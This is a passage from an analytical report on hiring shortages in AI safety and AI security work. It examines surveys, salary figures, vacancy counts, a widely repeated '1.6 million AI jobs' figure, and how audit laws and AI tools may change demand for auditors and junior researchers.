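
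MATS Research, which runs one of the best-known fellowships, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 about what employers lacked. The main shortage they reported was of senior researchers who could supervise others. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers, so even organisations with the money to hire more people hire only those who need almost no supervision.

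An employer can have too many applicants and still have too few staff. A hypothetical organisation with four senior researchers, each able to supervise three juniors, has room for 12 juniors. It rejects 98% of applicants if 600 people apply and 99% if 1,200 apply, but it does no more research with the larger pool. If it hires a fifth senior researcher, it can also take on three more juniors.

Higher pay solves the shortage of senior researchers only slowly, because an organisation that offers more money often hires from another in the same small field, which then has the vacancy. Some senior researchers can come from neighbouring fields such as cybersecurity or academic computer science. Otherwise, their number grows only as juniors gain experience, which juniors can't do if nobody has time to supervise them.

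The way organisations hire may make any shortage worse. The interviewees gave more weight to having worked with a candidate, or to a trusted colleague's recommendation, than to credentials, interviews or publications. This is a sensible way to avoid hiring mistakes when nobody has time to correct them, but it favours people with connections and probably leads organisations to overlook some capable candidates without them.

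MATS Research calls its findings a synthesis of impressions, and few of the interviews concerned governance jobs. It has an interest in concluding that fellowships are a crucial route into the field. But its finding that employers want senior staff more than junior staff is easier to believe, because the programme mostly trains juniors. Some larger organisations also told the interviewer that they had room for more staff but that internal limits on headcount stopped them from hiring, so more applicants wouldn't have helped them.

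Hong Kong has a similar pattern in AI work generally. HKUST (2026) compared ten years of LinkedIn data on more than 25,000 AI professionals with over 1,800 recent job advertisements. Most of the recent arrivals were junior, while many employers wanted experienced people who could lead projects. HKUST concluded that the city's main problem was matching people to jobs, rather than the number of people.

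The same mismatch extends to managers in AI safety. Employers report trouble finding research managers, who need enough technical knowledge to guide researchers but don't have to be brilliant researchers. They also struggle to find experienced heads of operations. A general operations job may attract hundreds of applicants, none of whom the employer wants to hire. An experienced manager from another industry may therefore have a better chance than the number of applicants suggests, although many employers also want evidence that candidates understand AI safety.

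### What the security surveys asked

AI security engineering means protecting models, their data and the systems they run on from theft, tampering and misuse. Nearly half of the AI labs' postings in the 80,000 Hours analysis called for information security skills, so demand is clear, but most of the evidence of a shortage comes from organisations that sell training or certificates.

The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software and sells technical courses and certificates, surveyed 400 people around the world who hired, trained or managed technical staff in February 2026. *2026 State of Tech Talent Report* (Gerosa, Lawson and Hermansen, 2026) found that 57% of organisations had a gap in AI security and risk management.

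The 57% figure combines "significant" and "minor" gaps. A company with nobody who understands AI security counts the same as one whose security team would like a short course on AI agents, so the figure can't show how many organisations have serious gaps.

Respondents to the same survey also reported whether their organisations had enough staff, which is closer to a test for a shortage. In cybersecurity and compliance, 40% said they were significantly or somewhat understaffed, down from 54% a year earlier. The 2025 survey had 556 respondents. The z-statistic used in the study of pymetrics applications is about 4 for this fall, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The two surveys may have reached different kinds of organisation, but taken at face value they suggest the shortage was easing.

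Shortages were worse in Europe. The Linux Foundation's *State of Tech Talent Europe 2026* found that 48% of employers were understaffed in cybersecurity and 61% had a gap in AI security.

Gerosa and colleagues conclude that employers should mostly train the staff they have. The foundation behind the report sells courses, so it is likely to look for that answer. The report's subtitle includes the phrase "an upskilling answer", and the head of the foundation's education business wrote the foreword. Describing the problem as "capability gaps" rather than empty posts also suits the foundation's business. Training may well be the right answer for many employers, though, since a security engineer who already knows the company's systems has less to learn than someone hired from outside.

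Intelligent CISO reports that in the 2026 workforce survey by the SANS Institute, another seller of security training, 95% of organisations said regulation affected their hiring, up from 40% in 2025. A change in the question, or in who answered it, could explain part of a rise this large, but the magazine gives neither the wording nor the sample size.

SANS also found that 27% of organisations reported a breach as a direct result of gaps in their workforce's abilities. However, a security manager who wants a bigger budget has a reason to blame staffing, and it is hard to know whether another engineer would have stopped a particular attack.

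Its figures on new jobs cover only organisations that were adding roles. Of these, 34% had filled posts for AI security specialists and 32% had added AI security engineers. If 40% of all organisations were adding roles, only about 14% of the total would have filled specialist posts. Both figures also count people whom employers managed to hire, so they show demand but not a shortage.

The most quoted number in the field is a worldwide "workforce gap" of 4.8 million, estimated in 2024 by ISC2, a professional body that certifies security workers. The gap was the difference between the number of people organisations said they needed to be properly secure and the number already working. About 5.5 million people worked in security then, so closing it would have meant nearly doubling the workforce. Few employers had budgets for anything like that much hiring.

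JobsPikr nevertheless describes the 4.8 million as unfilled positions. ISC2 itself left the estimate out of its 2025 study, which surveyed about 16,000 people, because respondents cared more about missing skills than about headcount. That was sensible, although missing skills are no easier to convert into a number of jobs. ISC2 also sells certificates in those skills.

### What AI security jobs pay

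If security specialists were becoming scarcer, their pay should be rising faster than that of other engineers. ITPro's *AI is changing team structures in cybersecurity and creating new roles* reports these salaries from SANS:

| Job | Salary |
|---|---|
| AI security engineer | About $185,000 on average |
| AI supply-chain security engineer | Up to $185,000 |
| AI red team specialist | Up to $220,000 |
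| AI governance, risk and compliance lead | $240,000 |

The salary figures can't show whether AI is driving pay up, as SANS says, because they cover only current pay. They also mix averages with maximums. High pay is consistent with a shortage, but it can persist without a new one, as it does for surgeons. A proper test would track pay for the same job over several years and compare it with pay for a similar job, such as an AI security engineer against a cloud engineer with equal experience.

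The salaries show that ordinary companies may struggle to compete with AI developers and the organisations that evaluate them. METR's infrastructure engineer would earn at least $285,548, about $100,000 more than the average AI security engineer in the SANS figures. Differences in seniority and location explain some of that gap. But a bank that offers $185,000 for the kind of engineer METR or Anthropic would hire will probably get no suitable applicants, and may report a shortage when the problem is its low offer.

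### From a skills gap to a vacancy

A reported gap can lead to a vacancy, but usually it doesn't have to. Take 1,000 companies, of which 570 report a gap in AI security:

- 300 train someone they already employ.
- 150 hire a contractor or buy software.
- 80 do nothing, because they have other priorities or no money.
- 40 advertise one job each.

The survey's headline would be that 57% of companies lack AI security skills, but there are only 40 vacancies. If 30 of the companies with vacancies hire someone suitable within a month, only ten are having real trouble hiring.

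These proportions are invented, but the general pattern is real. In the survey by Gerosa and colleagues, 57% of organisations said they dealt with gaps in technical skills by training existing staff, and 49% said they hired (respondents could choose more than one answer). A company that needs an engineer but can't afford one doesn't add to the demand for engineers, and 47% of organisations mentioned tight budgets as a barrier to adopting new technology, while 41% mentioned a lack of skilled people.

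Job advertisements are a closer measure of vacancies. CyberSeek (2025), which tracks the US security workforce, counted 514,359 listings in 12 months, up 12% on the year before. The count includes related technical jobs that need a lot of security knowledge, so the number of pure security jobs is lower.

A year's listings also aren't all open at once. If each stayed up for 60 days, about 85,000 would be open on an average day (514,359 × 60/365). Many of those would be for jobs that someone had left to fill a vacancy at another employer. Rob T. Lee of SANS found more than 2,500 active postings for AI and machine-learning security engineers on 21 March 2026, a sign that the occupation is real but small compared with security as a whole.

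Growth forecasts don't show whether there is a shortage either. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of information security analysts will grow 21% by 2035, compared with about 4% for all jobs. Li's *AI Talent Shortage* uses such forecasts to show which jobs are hard to fill. But the Bureau projects how many people will be employed, so its forecast assumes that employers will fill the jobs.

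A better method is to compare vacancies with people at the same level of skill. The European think tank interface set out to do this with job advertisements from one data company and career profiles from another. It sorted both into three levels, for people who only use AI, technical staff who apply basic AI methods, and engineers or researchers who build advanced systems. A country could have too many people at one level and too few at another, which a single national total would hide. A similar study of AI safety staff would also need to separate juniors from people who can supervise them.

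### The 1.6 million jobs

Articles about AI hiring often repeat that the world has 1.6 million open AI jobs and only 518,000 qualified people to fill them, or 3.2 jobs per person. IrishCentral used the figures to introduce a ranking of countries by AI talent from Teamed, a company that helps employers hire abroad.

Other pages attribute the numbers to Second Talent, a recruitment company that supplies developers from several Asian countries. AI Tech Connect's *The AI Talent Gap* (2026) cites a Second Talent press release, and *How to Recruit AI Talent in 2026* and JobsPikr also credit the company. Because these pages share a source, they don't count as separate pieces of evidence.

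The 1.6 million figure traces back to Second Talent, whose co-founder, Matt Li, now writes on the company's own page on the subject that there is no single global figure and that "anyone quoting one is guessing." He says this is because nobody reliably measures AI job openings by country and specialism together with the people available to fill them. His objection also applies to the 1.6 million figure.

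The figure of 1.6 million openings worldwide is also hard to reconcile with a US count. Veritone, citing Aspen Technology Labs, reports 69,539 AI-related openings in the United States in the second quarter of 2026. If both figures were right, the United States would have only about 4% of the world's openings, despite having the largest AI companies. The two counts may define an AI job differently, but only a very broad definition would explain a gap that large.

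Estimates of supply depend just as much on definitions. Lightcast's *From Hype to Hire* used more than 800 million online profiles and found about 280,000 AI engineers, plus 3.6 million other technology workers with AI skills. Including people with AI skills outside technology brings the total to roughly 11 million. With 1.6 million openings, the same data could support a claim of a shortage, with nearly six jobs for every AI engineer, or of a surplus, with about seven people with AI skills for every job.

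Another popular figure has been misreported. *How to Recruit AI Talent in 2026* says that 72% of employers have difficulty finding AI skills, citing a ManpowerGroup survey of 39,000 employers in 41 countries. According to TechIntelPro's *AI Skills Top Global Talent Shortage in 2026 Survey* (2026), the 72% had difficulty hiring in general, down from 74%. AI skills were the hardest to find, but not all of those employers were necessarily looking for them.

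Fierce Network's *New ICT jobs report reflects demand for more AI skills, experience* describes an industry study that found a "critical" gap in AI governance, ethics and security, meaning that the available people could meet only 30% of demand. The study gave the same label to writing prompts for chatbots. People can learn to write prompts fairly quickly, whereas learning to secure an AI developer's systems takes years, so some "critical" skills may not stay scarce.

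### What new audit laws would do

Audit laws will fairly suddenly require companies to pay people to do some of the work that safety experts want done. The Illinois requirement starts in little more than a year, and someone who begins a fellowship now won't be a senior evaluator by then. Developers will have to draw on people who already have relevant experience, which is likely to raise those people's pay.

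The size of the effect depends on what the law requires. An Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a company has kept its promises, and an experienced accountant or security assessor could do much of that after learning some AI. The Massachusetts bill would require evaluations every four months, which would take many more people who can test a model for dangerous abilities. Irwin reports that two members of Congress, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, are working on a bill that would have the government do some of the work while IVOs build up their staff. That could ease the rush to hire, but only if the government can recruit from the same pool of people on lower pay.

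Strict independence rules would further reduce the supply of auditors, so lawmakers who want both very strict independence and frequent audits should expect a longer wait.

### Competition for the same people

AI developers can outbid non-profits and governments for staff by offering shares. Hiring an evaluator from METR or Britain's AI Security Institute may make a developer safer. It doesn't change the total number of skilled people, but it leaves the public with one fewer independent person to check the developer's safety.

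Donors can raise pay at non-profits, as METR's salaries show. Beyond some point, further raises mostly move people between good organisations. Extra money does more when it attracts someone who wasn't working on AI safety, such as an engineer from a bank or a manager from a hospital.

### Training for the missing jobs

Another fellowship for junior researchers would add people to the most crowded part of the field. Programmes that prepare people to supervise research, or that retrain experienced security engineers, would help employers fill the posts they say they can't. Few programmes train people for AI security, though the labs advertise many jobs in it.

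Employers also suggested more efficient ways to find the people who already exist. One idea that MATS Research collected was a four-week work trial used only to assess candidates. Programmes could screen four or five times as many people this way, though they would get less research out of them. Another was a standard evaluation that a mentor would write for every fellow, covering points such as judgement, speed and independence, so that employers could compare candidates without knowing them or their friends. Both ideas would help mainly if employers are overlooking good people, rather than facing a real shortage of them.

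The gap is different in governance jobs, where many technically strong candidates don't know how a government agency or legislature works. Interviewees thought that people learn this mostly by working in one. A placement in a congressional office may therefore help a future regulator of auditors more than another research project would.

### AI that does part of the work

If AI can do much of an auditor's work, employers might need fewer auditors, but the Hugging Face investigation shows why they might also need more. Hall and Thompson (2026) note in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the chunks of text that a model processes. Even at an average of one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per transcript and more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all.

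The investigators had AI agents do most of the reading instead, and OpenAI had to raise the team's limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million by the last visit. The agents didn't take anyone's job, because no one would have paid for 30 years of reading. Without them, the investigation would have covered a small sample. Their work also gave three experienced people a great deal to check.

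Beginners' jobs are more at risk from AI. MATS Research's interviewees said that senior engineers got much more out of AI tools because they could spot badly designed code, which juniors tended to accept. They expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. A senior researcher who can supervise three juniors might be able to supervise a dozen AI agents instead, which would ease the shortage of supervisors and remove the reason for hiring the juniors.

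Something like this may already be happening in security. According to Intelligent CISO, among organisations in the SANS survey whose roles had changed, 32% had cut security analysts and 22% had cut incident responders, jobs in which many senior staff started their careers. But the evidence is mixed. In the worldwide survey by Gerosa and colleagues, the share of organisations adding entry-level technical jobs because of AI was 8 percentage points higher than the share cutting them, though in Europe it was 3 points lower.

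If employers stop hiring beginners, they will save money at first but run short of experienced people several years later. No single employer has much reason to prevent this, because a junior it trains may leave for a competitor. Governments and donors who want more auditors in the 2030s may therefore have to pay some organisations to hire juniors they don't need today.
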